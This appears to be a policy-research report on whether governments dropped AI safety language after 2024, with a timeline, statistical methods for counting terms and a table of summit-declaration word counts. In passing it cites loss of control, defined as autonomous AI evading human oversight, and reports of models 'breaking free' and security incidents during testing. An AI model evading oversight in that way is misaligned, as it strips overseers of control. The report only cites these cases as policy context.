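# Measuring whether governments dropped safety language from their AI documents

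## The claim that governments stopped talking about AI safety

"AI safety" is the usual name for work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024 governments also used the term for their joint discussions of the technology. The UK hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a second meeting followed in Seoul in May 2024, and several countries founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. France called the next meeting, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to investment and economic opportunity. Within days commentators wrote that governments had stopped talking about safety and started talking about growth, adoption and security.

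*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Jakub Kraus, Lawfare, August 2025) made the fullest case. Kraus started from the statement on AI and prosperity that G7 leaders had just issued, then looked for the same shift away from safety elsewhere. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, AI companies signed a pledge to protect elections from AI. It expired at the end of the year, and nobody brought a replacement in 2025. NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024 with a section on misuse, and a year later published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need. The European Commission withdrew its AI liability directive, the UK kept postponing its AI bill, and the US Congress considered banning most state AI laws. Kraus holds the Trump administration responsible for much of this, but not all, because France, with Germany and Italy, was already opposing EU rules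 for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election.

Others had reached a similar view straight after Paris. Mark Scott, in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), wrote on the summit's last day that attention had moved almost entirely to competition. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for a London defence think tank, thought that the organisers had cut discussion of risk out altogether: companies ended up presenting their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet gave the mood a name in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. A year later, after the fourth summit, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) traced a move away from safety as the organising frame, towards spreading AI widely and using it for development. (Framing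 means presenting an issue so that one problem, cause or remedy stands out.)

These observers are well informed, and some were present at the events they describe. But Kraus chose his examples because they show the shift. He also lists counterexamples, including new state laws in California, Texas and Utah and joint testing by several safety institutes, and calls them increasingly the exception. Checking that claim about proportions would require a total number of cases, which he doesn't give.

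The British record before 2025 does not fit Scott's claim that AI policymaking had until recently focused almost exclusively on safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK policy, describes a March 2023 white paper that put growth ahead of emerging risks. It also reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak insisted shortly before Bletchley that he would not rush to regulate. Kraus's own account of the G7 begins with several years of enthusiasm from 2016. So 2023 looks more like a peak than a normal year, which would make it a high baseline for any comparison.

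### What "AI safety" covers

Officials use "AI safety" to refer to at least four kinds of harm. The first is accidents, in which a system malfunctions and hurts people. The second is misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into computers or design a pathogen. The third is loss of control, which the UK Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes as a situation "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The fourth is bias and misinformation, which covers unfair decisions about people and false content in large quantities.

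Few documents cover all four, though President Biden's 2023 executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI came close. It dealt with discrimination, privacy and worker protection, and required developers of the most advanced systems to report training runs and safety tests to the government. The governments at Bletchley concentrated on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

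"Security", "trustworthy" and "responsible" overlap in meaning with "safety" but are not synonyms for it. "Security" suggests an adversary, so it easily covers misuse, but it covers accidents less easily and bias hardly at all. Loss of control can be treated as either a safety or a security problem, and British ministers now propose to address it through a cyber security bill. "Trustworthy" usually describes a system that its users can rely on, which includes privacy and fairness but has little to do with catastrophe. "Responsible" describes the conduct of the people who build or use AI, and NATO favoured the word for military uses of AI.

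A government that stops studying biased software but keeps testing models for knowledge of bioweapons has therefore stopped working on AI safety in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. Two commentators can disagree about whether it has dropped AI safety and both have their facts right.

### Why some US Republicans distrust the phrase

If American officials used the word "safety" less after January 2025, part of the reason is political. Kraus describes a belief, common in some Republican circles, that "AI safety" is a polite name for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship around race and gender. President Trump signed an order against "woke AI". His July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended removing misinformation,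 diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, the Commerce Department's guide to handling AI risks. Kraus grants that the suspicion has some basis, since all three topics appear in the G7's 2023 code of conduct.

The US administration's other grievance is foreign regulation. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, then attacked European rules on data protection and online services. The administration regards such rules as a tax on American companies, so it can hear talk of "safety" as the start of a trade dispute.

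An official who wants to keep testing models for hacking ability thus has a good reason to call the work security, standards, or evaluation. To the extent that officials do this, use of the word "safety" falls more than the work itself. Kraus feared a worse outcome, in which dislike of a few contested topics would turn into suspicion of any discussion of risk. There is some evidence for this. Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary cites a Times report that the US wanted no reference to existential risk in the Paris statement. Human extinction is not a diversity topic, so by then the aversion had spread beyond the topics that first provoked it.

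### The case that little was lost

Those who doubt the retreat accept that the vocabulary changed. Their argument is that the work changed much less.

Substitution means replacing one word with another while some or all of the content stays the same. In September 2026, for example, Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and that the new term means whatever US law already defines as AI. The State Department then extended the wording to emails, speeches and official titles, but preserved legal language and historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. The phrase "artificial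 intelligence" would therefore be expected to become much less common in new US documents that autumn, but the drop would not be evidence of a change in policy.

The renaming of the safety institutes is a less clear case. Kraus anticipates the objection that Britain's change was just a rebranding. He answers that the institute, which pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, also gave up work on bias and freedom of speech. That is a fair answer, but it shows only that the institute's subject narrowed.

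Some safety advocates wanted safety talks to have a narrower subject. In the same commentary that lamented the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against steering the next summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He preferred separate channels for the safety and security risks of the most advanced models, partly because he thought the US government would accept them more easily. According to Ritchie and colleagues, UK lawmakers and regulators worried mainly about bias and unfair decisions from 2016 until 2022, and severe risks from frontier AI became central only in 2023. On that account, the UK had already begun to narrow the subject at Bletchley, when interest in safety was at its height.

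Britain refused to sign the Paris statement and complained that it did too little on national security. Campos and Touzet, in their RUSI piece, took the refusal as a possible sign that Britain would defend the work begun at Bletchley. One refusal is weak evidence of that. The US also declined to sign, and observers attributed its decision partly to the statement's language on diversity.

Another argument is that adoption depends on safety, because hospitals and firms will not use AI they do not trust. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) states that the economic gains will come only if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. Under the heading "AI safety abides", Brookings pointed to similar language about trust in the New Delhi declaration. It also cited April 2025 guidance that tells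 US agencies to prefer AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

The case is weakest for harms to people who aren't customers. Safety policy meant to encourage adoption covers the harms that frighten buyers, such as outages, leaks and wrong answers. If a stranger uses a model to design a pathogen, the victims are mostly people who never bought the product, and the goal of keeping customers confident provides no particular reason to protect them. The Treasury did include biological threats on its list, so the British version of the argument covers more than its logic requires.

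### Words, attention and resources

Much of the dispute comes from conflating a decline in safety language with a decline in attention to safety or in resources for it. Kraus's evidence covers all three. The G7 statement is evidence about wording, the missing pledge at Munich is about attention, and the institutes' new tasks are about what governments pay people to do.

The claim about words is that governments now use less safety language, meaning words and phrases about preventing harm from AI, including "safety", "safe", "risk", "harm" and "loss of control". A fall in these terms across comparable official documents would support the claim, especially if "security" and "trustworthy" did not become more common in their place. If those words did become more common in passages about the same dangers, governments would have changed their wording but would still be discussing the subject. A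 single striking document is weak evidence, because leaders writing about prosperity will use different words from leaders writing about catastrophe, whatever they think about either.

Salience, meaning how much attention an actor gives an issue compared with other issues, is harder to observe. It can fall even when the wording stays the same, as when the organisers of the Paris summit left discussion of the newly released International AI Safety Report to a back room. Signs of a fall would include safety moving from the opening of a strategy to an annex, or losing its place in the legislative programme. Evidence against a fall would include ministers continuing to raise the subject unprompted, or new meetings devoted to it. If governments took Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice and moved safety into its own channels, the subject would disappear from the big summits without any loss of attention overall.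 Because salience is relative, it also falls when everything around the issue grows, and the summit series grew from a closed event about risk to one in New Delhi that was open to 300,000 people.

The best evidence about resources is outturn (the money a government actually spends in a financial year), staff numbers and an institution's mandate (the tasks and limits the government formally sets for it). Falling outturn or the loss of testing staff would support the claim, while steady or rising spending on the same work would count against it, whatever the institution is called. Announcements are poor evidence either way, since ministers can announce the same money twice or never spend it. Laws are hard to assess in terms of resources. The Commission saved almost nothing by withdrawing its liability directive, yet people harmed by AI lost the prospect of an easier route to compensation.

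The three do not always occur together. Labour promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and returned to the promise in the King's Speech, but it had not passed such a law when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. In the US, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, likewise reported that officials were working with companies on secret safety measures. A study of published documents would count the British promise but miss the American framework.

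### From Bletchley to November 2026

All the commentators who described a retreat wrote before the second half of 2026, when much of the safety language came back. The dates below up to July 2025 come from Kraus and Ritchie and colleagues, unless another source is cited.

- November 2023: the UK hosts the Bletchley summit and founds its AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the US launches an institute of its own.
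- May 2024: leading AI developers promise at Seoul to adopt safety frameworks for their frontier systems.
- July 2024: Labour wins the UK election on a manifesto that includes binding rules for frontier developers.
- Autumn 2024: the US announces an international network of safety institutes.
- January 2025: Trump rescinds Biden's executive order, a step that DFRLab connected with a wider turn against checks on AI.
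- January 2025: the UK publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan.
- February 2025: the US and the UK decline to sign the Paris statement, and the UK renames AISI the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: G7 leaders issue their prosperity statement, and the US renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- July 2025: the White House publishes an AI Action Plan that attacks "onerous regulation".
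- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit, with adoption and development as its themes.
- June 2026: the Trump administration proposes to vet AI models, which, in the account of PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), dismays companies that had bet on a hands-off policy.
- August 2026: the White House completes its unpublished testing framework.
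- September 2026: Trump calls for leaving AI "exactly where it is", a position that Gold (2026), in *View*, describes as isolated even beside Xi Jinping's.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the "super intelligence" order, and the White House unveils an accord with AI companies.
- 12 October 2026: the UK announces work on AI incidents, near misses and loss of control.
- 24 October 2026: the UK Treasury announces more money for the AI Security Institute.
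- November 2026: PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reveals that staff at the US centre, by now under a third name, are reporting informally to a White House office.

Governments most likely returned to talking about AI safety because of a series of accidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the rise in concern with security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The return was uneven across countries. In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. In Washington, Vance was still recommending cooperation with companies over regulation, Robles (2026) reported in late September in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. That accord was nonbinding, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets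 First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed to deadlines for four of its goals and gave the companies until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

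## How to count terms so that the claim can fail

The claim about words is easier to test than the claims about attention and resources, because anyone can search a document for "safety". But an analyst who already believes that governments have or haven't retreated can keep changing the documents, search terms and dates until the results support that belief. To prevent this, the analyst has to make the main choices before counting and write down which result would refute the claim.

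### Choices to make before counting

The corpus is the set of documents in which the analyst counts terms. A sound rule for choosing them includes every document in a defined class, such as every leaders' declaration from an AI summit or every national AI strategy that a G7 government published between 2023 and 2026. "Government documents about AI safety" is a bad rule because it selects documents for containing the safety language that the analyst is trying to measure.

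In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied how OpenAI used words such as "ethics" and "safety" in public between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of its website. They also went through 180 research publications, found a form of the word "ethics" in 31, and kept 30 of those for close reading. They rightly calculated the share of publications containing the word, 17.2%, from all 180, because counting only the papers they kept would have made it 100%.

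The labels in an archive can change after publication. Wilfley and colleagues found that an OpenAI essay from 2023 was first labeled "Safety & Alignment" and later only "Safety", so a count of labels depends on the day of the count. Labels are also a poor substitute for the text. Of 52 research articles labeled "Ethics & Safety", only 7 used the word "ethics" in the body. The analyst should save a dated copy of every document and count the terms in its text.

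The dictionary is the fixed list of terms that the analyst counts as signs of a concept. Every term on a list for safety language introduces its own errors. Including "risk" means that a minister's warning about the risk of falling behind China counts as safety language, but leaving it out means that a paragraph on the risk of AI-designed pathogens may not count at all. Wilfley and colleagues sensibly combined "safe", "safety" and "safely" into one concept, but the analyst still has to decide whether to include "safeguard" and "safe harbour", and whether "AI safety risks" is one hit or two.

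Counting every occurrence of a word measures emphasis, while counting the documents that use it at least once measures how widely it has spread. Either way, a strategy with all 40 mentions in an annex scores the same as one with 40 mentions spread over every chapter. If the claim is about demotion, meaning a fall in the prominence of safety relative to other aims, the analyst should count mentions in the opening, the main chapters and the annexes separately.

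The start and end dates belong in the same written plan, along with the result that would refute the claim. The analyst might decide that the claim fails unless the rate of safety words drops by at least a quarter, the drop is larger than chance would easily produce, and it remains after adding passages that describe the same dangers as security issues. Choosing the threshold before seeing the numbers matters more than its exact value.

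### Rates, and comparing like with like

Long documents contain more of every word, so the basic measure is the term rate, the number of occurrences per 1,000 words:

term rate = 1,000 × hits ÷ total words

Word counts can mislead if they are not divided by the total number of words. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared how Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate spoke about abortion in 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's raw counts from the other's made "the", "of" and "and" look like Republican words, because Republicans had spoken more. The mistake is less obvious when an analyst looks at a single interesting word. OpenAI's yearly counts are also raw. "Safe" and its variants went from 24 in 2021 to 687 in 2024, but the company was also publishing more, and the counts alone cannot separate greater emphasis on safety from greater output.

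Dividing by length does not make different kinds of document comparable. A two-page communiqué has room for little except aims, while a hundred-page strategy has chapters on skills and data centres that lower the frequency of terms about other subjects. Word choice also depends on the audience. A form of "ethics" appeared in 3.8% of articles on OpenAI's website, against 17.2% of its research publications. If a company with those rates published equal numbers of articles and papers one year and four articles for every paper the next, the share of its documents that mention ethics would drop from 10.5% to 6.5%, even though the rate for each kind of document stayed the same.

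Governments shift between document formats, so the analyst should compare declarations with declarations and budget speeches with budget speeches, from the same issuer where possible. If the mix of formats has changed, the analyst should calculate a rate for each format and combine the rates using the same weights every year.

### What a small count can show

In an invented example, a declaration of 1,500 words contains 24 safety words, and its 1,200-word successor contains 9. The rates are 16 and 7.5 per 1,000 words, so the second is 0.47 times the first. A newspaper could fairly report that safety language had more than halved.

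To judge whether chance could produce such a drop, the usual starting point is the Poisson model, which treats each occurrence as an independent event with a constant average rate. Under that model the natural logarithm of the ratio has a standard error that depends only on the two counts:

standard error = √(1/24 + 1/9) = 0.39

95% interval = exp(ln 0.47 ± 1.96 × 0.39) = 0.22 to 1.01

A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions. This one runs from a fall of 78% to a rise of 1%, so the data are compatible with no change but also with a steep fall, and they are not evidence that nothing happened. If the rate had stayed constant, the 33 hits would on average have split 18 to 15, in line with the lengths of the texts. The actual split of 24 to 9 is unusual but not extraordinary. With ten times as much text and the same rates (240 hits in 15,000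 words and 90 in 12,000), the interval narrows to a fall of between 40% and 63%, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

If the two declarations are the only ones of their kind, nobody has drawn a sample, and anyone who only wants to describe the fall from 16 to 7.5 can do without an interval. But people who cite such a fall usually mean that the drafters had become less inclined to write about safety. For that claim, the text is one of many that the same officials could have produced under the same instructions, perhaps with an extra sentence or one less repetition. The interval then describes how far the count might move because of such accidents of drafting. Monroe and colleagues took this approach when they modelled senators' words as random draws, even though they had the record of what senators said on each topic.

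Readers may reject that model of how texts are produced. Even if they accept it, the interval accounts only for chance variation in wording, not for errors from a bad dictionary or from comparing different kinds of documents.

Another check, which doesn't use the Poisson model, compares the rates in the Bletchley and Seoul declarations with those in the later Paris and New Delhi declarations. If the four rates were in random order, both later ones would be lower than both earlier ones one time in six, so four summits alone can't establish a trend in wording. With three texts on each side, the chance would drop to one in twenty.

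### Zero counts and clustering

A document that never mentions safety, such as the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity, makes a better headline than a document that mentions it half as often. Its evidential weight depends on its length. Suppose a government's texts normally contain 3 safety words per 1,000. An 800-word text would then contain 2.4 on average, and under the Poisson model the chance of none at all is

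exp(−2.4) = 0.09

or about 9%. For a text of 2,000 words the chance is only 0.25%. Looked at from the other side, a zero in 800 words rules out, at the usual 95% level, only rates above about 3.7 per 1,000.

Zeros are even weaker evidence when someone picks them out from many texts. If ten such texts appear in a year, there is a 61% chance that at least one lacks the word, so someone who reads all ten can find a zero to write about in most years.

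Even the 9% is probably too low, because words cluster in real documents. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (Ahmed, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026) defines this burstiness as the tendency of some words to be repeated in concentrated bursts within a few documents. A drafter who starts a paragraph on safety is likely to use the word again within a few lines, while a text on another subject may not contain it at all.

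Words specific to a text's subject are burstier than general words, meaning that their occurrences cluster more. *Modelling Word Burstiness in Natural Language* (2017) compares "also" and "dna" in a collection of medical texts. The two words occur nearly the same number of times, but "also" is spread thinly (216 occurrences in 180 documents), while "dna" is much more concentrated. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) reports that the words in one book's glossary were on average more than twice as bursty as the book's vocabulary as a whole. In a document about AI, "safety" is the kind of word that would belong in the glossary.

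The standard remedy is the negative binomial distribution. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025), a study of who wrote the Federalist Papers, explains it as a mixture: within each document an author uses a word at a steady Poisson rate, but the rate itself varies from one document to the next. If the mean is μ, the variance is μ(1 + μ/k) instead of μ, where a small k means strong clustering. The chance of a zero becomes

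(1 + μ/k)^(−k)

With μ at 2.4, this gives a 14% chance of a zero count for k = 5 and 29% for k = 1. Clustering also makes the comparison of the two invented declarations less precise, because it adds 1/k to the squared standard error for each text. With k = 5, the interval around the rate ratio of 0.47 runs from 0.11 to 2.0, so the counts are compatible even with a doubling of the underlying rate.

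Estimating k takes many documents. *Variable Word Rate N-grams* fits the distribution to word counts from 2,583 documents. An analyst with four declarations has to use a value estimated from a larger collection of similar texts, or show the result for several values. The correction may matter less for very short texts, where *A Gamma-Poisson Mixture Topic Model for Short Text* (2020) found a simple Poisson model workable. For government prose, 9% is best treated as a lower limit.

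### Emphasis scores and comparisons: tf-idf and log-odds

Many studies of AI policy report a score called tf-idf, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which picks out the words that characterise a document within a collection. In its standard form,

tf-idf = n × ln(d/b)

where n is the number of times the term occurs in the document, d is the number of documents in the collection, and b is the number that contain the term. Suppose that one of ten declarations uses "loss of control" six times and no other declaration uses it. The score is 6 × ln 10, or 13.8. If the same declaration uses "safety" 40 times but the other nine also contain the word, "safety" scores zero, because ln(10/10) is zero.

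A score that gives less weight to terms found in more documents helps search engines tell documents apart, but it is awkward for measuring priorities. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) applies a version of this score to the national AI strategies of the six Gulf monarchies. It counts only whether a strategy mentions a principle, so each score depends on how many of the six strategies mention it. All six mention privacy, so its weight is 0. Three mention robustness and safety, which gives a weight of ln(6/3), or 0.69. Only Saudi Arabia's mentions collaboration, which gets 1.79. The paper properly uses these scores to separate shared principles from rare ones, but a hasty reader could conclude that the Gulf states care least about privacy. The weights also depend on the exact formula. The version in the paper's methods section lacks the logarithm and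 would have given privacy a weight of 1.

The score fails in a simple before-and-after comparison. If the analyst pools all documents from 2023 into one text and all those from 2025 into another, the collection has only two members, and any word that occurs in both scores zero. "Safety" could fall from 500 occurrences to one and still score zero. Monroe and colleagues had this problem when they compared two parties. Only words that a single party used received any weight, and "bankruptcy" ranked among the most partisan words in the abortion debate.

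Tf-idf measures emphasis but doesn't test a hypothesis. It has no standard error and no value that means "no change". Ahmed and colleagues showed that common variants of the formula appear within a statistic that measures burstiness, which gives tf-idf a stronger theoretical basis than people once thought. But they note that their construction is not a test in the classical sense, because they offer no way to calculate p-values.

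For comparing two periods, the better tool is the one that Monroe and colleagues developed, the log-odds ratio with a prior. The odds of a word are its occurrences divided by the occurrences of all other words. The prior works like an imaginary text added to each real one, containing the word at its normal background rate. If y is the number of hits in a period, n the total number of words, and a and A the hits and words in the imaginary text, then

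δ = ln((y₂ + a) ÷ (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)) − ln((y₁ + a) ÷ (n₁ + A − y₁ − a))

variance of δ ≈ 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)

z = δ ÷ √variance

By convention, a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 marks a difference that chance would seldom produce. In the invented pair of declarations, z without a prior is −1.96, right at the threshold. Adding 1,000 imaginary words with a background rate of 10 per 1,000 moves the odds ratio from 0.46 to 0.63 and z to −1.6. The prior pulls weak evidence towards "no difference", and has less effect as the real texts get longer. It also prevents words with a count of zero from having an infinite odds ratio.

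The Senate speeches show why the variance matters. By plain odds, "April" was more Republican than "baby", because Republicans had 7.4 times the Democrats' odds of using "April" and 5.4 times their odds of using "baby". Odds ratios exaggerate differences in rare words, while differences in proportions are dominated by common words like "to" and "the". After Monroe and colleagues divided by the standard error, the lists made political sense. Republicans spoke about the baby and the medical procedure, and Democrats spoke about women and their right to choose. Adding an informative prior then replaced words such as "the" and "not" among the top Republican words with "infant" and "brutal".

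They also ran a check that studies of government language should copy. They applied a related model, with a prior that forces weak differences to exactly zero, to speeches congratulating sports teams, where the parties had no reason to differ, and found almost no differences. An analyst of AI documents could run the same check on a subject where policy did not change. If half the vocabulary there also appears to have shifted, the problem is in the corpus.

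The method can rank every word in the corpus, which may show that "security" or "adoption" rose while "safety" fell. This ranking is exploratory, because among 5,000 words whose use has not changed, about 250 could have z-scores beyond ±1.96 by chance. The threshold is a fair test only for a word the analyst named in advance.

### Checking the count by reading

Everything so far assumes that each match for a listed term is a real instance of the concept. In *Text as Data* (2013), a standard guide to automated analysis of political texts, Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart argue that researchers must validate their method against human reading on each new body of text, because all such methods rest on simplified models of language and one that works on one body of text may fail on the next. They are particularly wary of word lists borrowed from another field. A general list of negative words,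 for example, includes "tax" and "cost", which are neutral in a company's accounts.

Two numbers summarise the check. Precision is the share of counted passages that really concern the concept. Recall is the share of passages about the concept that the count finds. To estimate precision, somebody reads a random sample of the hits. Recall takes more work, because the reader has to go through passages that the search did not flag and look for discussions of safety in other words. With both numbers, the analyst can correct the count:

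estimated true total = hits × precision ÷ recall

This matters most when officials replace one word with another. Suppose, in another invented case, that a search for "safety" finds 100 passages in one year and 60 two years later. Precision is 0.9 in both years, but recall falls from 0.8 to 0.5 because officials have begun to describe many of the same dangers as security problems. The corrected totals are 100 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 112.5 and 60 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 108, so the number of passages on the subject fell by 4%, although the number the search found fell by 40%.

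The correction has its own margin of error. In the later year the search found 54 genuine passages and missed another 54. If the missed ones are among 900 unflagged passages, a reader who checks 200 at random will find about 12, but another sample of 200 might well contain 8 or 18. The true total in the later year could therefore be anywhere from roughly a quarter lower to a quarter higher than in the earlier one. The headline figure of 40% is wrong in this example, but the total may still have changed. Narrowing the range would require reading more of the unflagged passages.

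Precision, the share of hits that have the meaning you want to count, can also change over time. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports on news sentences that mentioned AI and contained language about danger. Two people coded 200 from the six months before ChatGPT's release and 200 from the six months after. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. In many of the other sentences, AI was protecting people against some other threat, or no clear danger was named. If "risk" had returned the same number of hits in both periods, the count would have hidden a doubling in warnings about AI itself.

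*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed 48 studies that used trained software to classify text. Of these, 85% reported figures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for classification errors. The paper shows that systematic errors can create false findings, although many people believe that errors only blur a result and make researchers too cautious. It notes that the argument also applies to dictionaries. In its main example, a classifier with 92% accuracy mislabelled comments as toxic more often when the writers had mentioned their race or ethnicity. Toxicity was linked to the number of likes a comment received when measured with the classifier's labels, but not with human labels. In a study of governments, the dangerous errors are those that depend on the date, as the errors caused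 by substitution do.

Human readers disagree too. If two people code the same passages, the raw rate of agreement flatters them, because they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 100 passages as being about safety, and 12 of their choices are the same. They also agree that 72 passages are not about safety, so they agree on 84% overall. Two people marking 20% at random would agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so kappa is 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 0.5. That is mediocre, and the coders need a clearer definition before anyone relies on their work. Albous and colleagues reported 0.78 for the Gulf strategies, which by convention is substantial agreement.

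A high kappa shows that coders apply a definition in the same way, but the definition may still be wrong. Two coders who expect a retreat may also both read one into a vague sentence. Removing dates and letterheads and shuffling the passages makes this harder. The same precautions make sense when a language model does the coding.

### Words, names and dates that mislead

Some words have more than one meaning, and how often each meaning is used changes over time. In the OpenAI corpus, "policy" occurred 143 times in web articles from 2017, 10 times in those from 2020 and 122 times in those from 2024. The early mentions were mostly about reinforcement learning, a training method in which a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. The word commonly referred to governance and usage rules only in the later years, so the counts don't show that the company lost interest in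 public policy and then regained it. Similarly, in government documents, "safety" may refer to roads or food, and "security" to borders, energy supplies or pensions.

A search for safety terms counts hostile and negated mentions as safety language. It would include JD Vance's remark in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Ted Cruz's phrase "so-called 'safety' standards". If opponents attack a term often enough, its rate can rise as support for it falls. The analyst should code the attitude of each passage separately, at least in speeches.

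Names cause larger errors, because official prose repeats them. Suppose a 5,000-word strategy names Britain's AI Safety Institute 15 times and uses "safety" 25 times elsewhere, a rate of 8 per 1,000 words. If the government reissued it with only the institute's name changed, to the AI Security Institute, the rate would fall by 37.5%, to 5 per 1,000, and "security" would gain 15 mentions. The renaming may be important evidence, but it is one event and should not be counted 15 times. The simplest solution is to report the rate with and without proper names. Job titles cause the same problem on a smaller scale. The OpenAI article that used "ethics" most often announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. Dataset names can also affect the count. A 2023 OpenAI paper, for example, cited a dataset called ETHICS.

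Translation can create or erase the distinction between safety and security, on which the argument depends. German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Chinese *anquan* can each mean either, so the translator often chooses which word appears in English, and a change of translator could look like a change of policy. Albous and colleagues used professional translators for the Arabic strategies, had the results translated back as a check, and kept a glossary of key terms in both languages. These steps catch mistakes, but they cannot recover a distinction that the original language does not make. Errors can also come from scanned pages. About 17% of the Gulf text needed character recognition, with an estimated error rate below 5%, and the search will miss any misread words.

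Finally, the dates a count covers can change the result. OpenAI's count for "safe" drops by about half, from 687 in 2024 to 322 in 2025, but the 2025 figure stops in July. At the same monthly pace, the full year would have reached about 550, a fall of 20%. The counts for "risk", "policy", "alignment" and "trustworthy" also drop by about half. When unrelated words fall by the same proportion, the most likely cause is a shorter period or a smaller corpus.

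Even when a comparison uses only complete years, the choice of first and last year can change the result. Suppose a government's rate of safety words per 1,000 is 4 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 8 in 2024, 5 in 2025 and 11 in 2026. The rate falls by 58% from 2023 to 2025, rises by 25% from 2022 to 2025, and falls by 8% from 2023 to 2026. An honest analyst publishes the rate for every year and shows how the result changes with other reasonable starting points. This matters for AI policy because safety language peaked around the Bletchley summit and returned in late 2026.

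## Summit declarations and G7 statements

Summit declarations are a good test of the claim that governments dropped safety language. They come from one series of meetings, the main ones are fairly similar in length, and a government that dislikes a word can refuse to sign until the drafters remove it. But there are very few declarations, and the meetings differed in many ways besides their dates.

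The British hosts published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on behalf of 28 countries and the European Union. The Seoul summit produced three texts in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) as its annex. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The statement of the Paris AI Action Summit (2025) has 60 signatories, and the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 92. The G7 (2025) leaders' statement on AI for prosperity and the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are outside the summit series but useful for comparison. The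 Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Paris Declaration after nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026.

### The counts

The figures below are hand counts made for this report. They cover the body of each text, including the G7 annex, but leave out titles, section headings and lists of signatories. "Safe" includes "safely", "risk/harm" includes "harmful", "trust" includes "trusted" and "trustworthy", and "innovation" includes "innovative". Hyphenated compounds such as "risk-based" count, but "cybersecurity" and "safeguards" don't. Each cell gives the number of hits, then the rate per 1,000 words.

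| Text | Signatories | Words | Safe, safety | Secure, security | Risk, harm | Trust | Growth, innovation, opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | 29 | 1,135 | 15 (13.2) | 1 (0.9) | 22 (19.4) | 3 (2.6) | 7 (6.2) |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 11 | 682 | 12 (17.6) | 2 (2.9) | 4 (5.9) | 2 (2.9) | 7 (10.3) |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | 11 | 431 | 15 (34.8) | 2 (4.6) | 2 (4.6) | 1 (2.3) | 2 (4.6) |
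| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 28 | 1,771 | 25 (14.1) | 11 (6.2) | 22 (12.4) | 6 (3.4) | 7 (4.0) |
| Paris Statement, Feb 2025 | 60 | 796 | 6 (7.5) | 2 (2.5) | 1 (1.3) | 4 (5.0) | 5 (6.3) |
| G7 AI for Prosperity, June 2025 | G7 leaders | 1,780 | 1 (0.6) | 9 (5.1) | 1 (0.6) | 12 (6.7) | 20 (11.2) |
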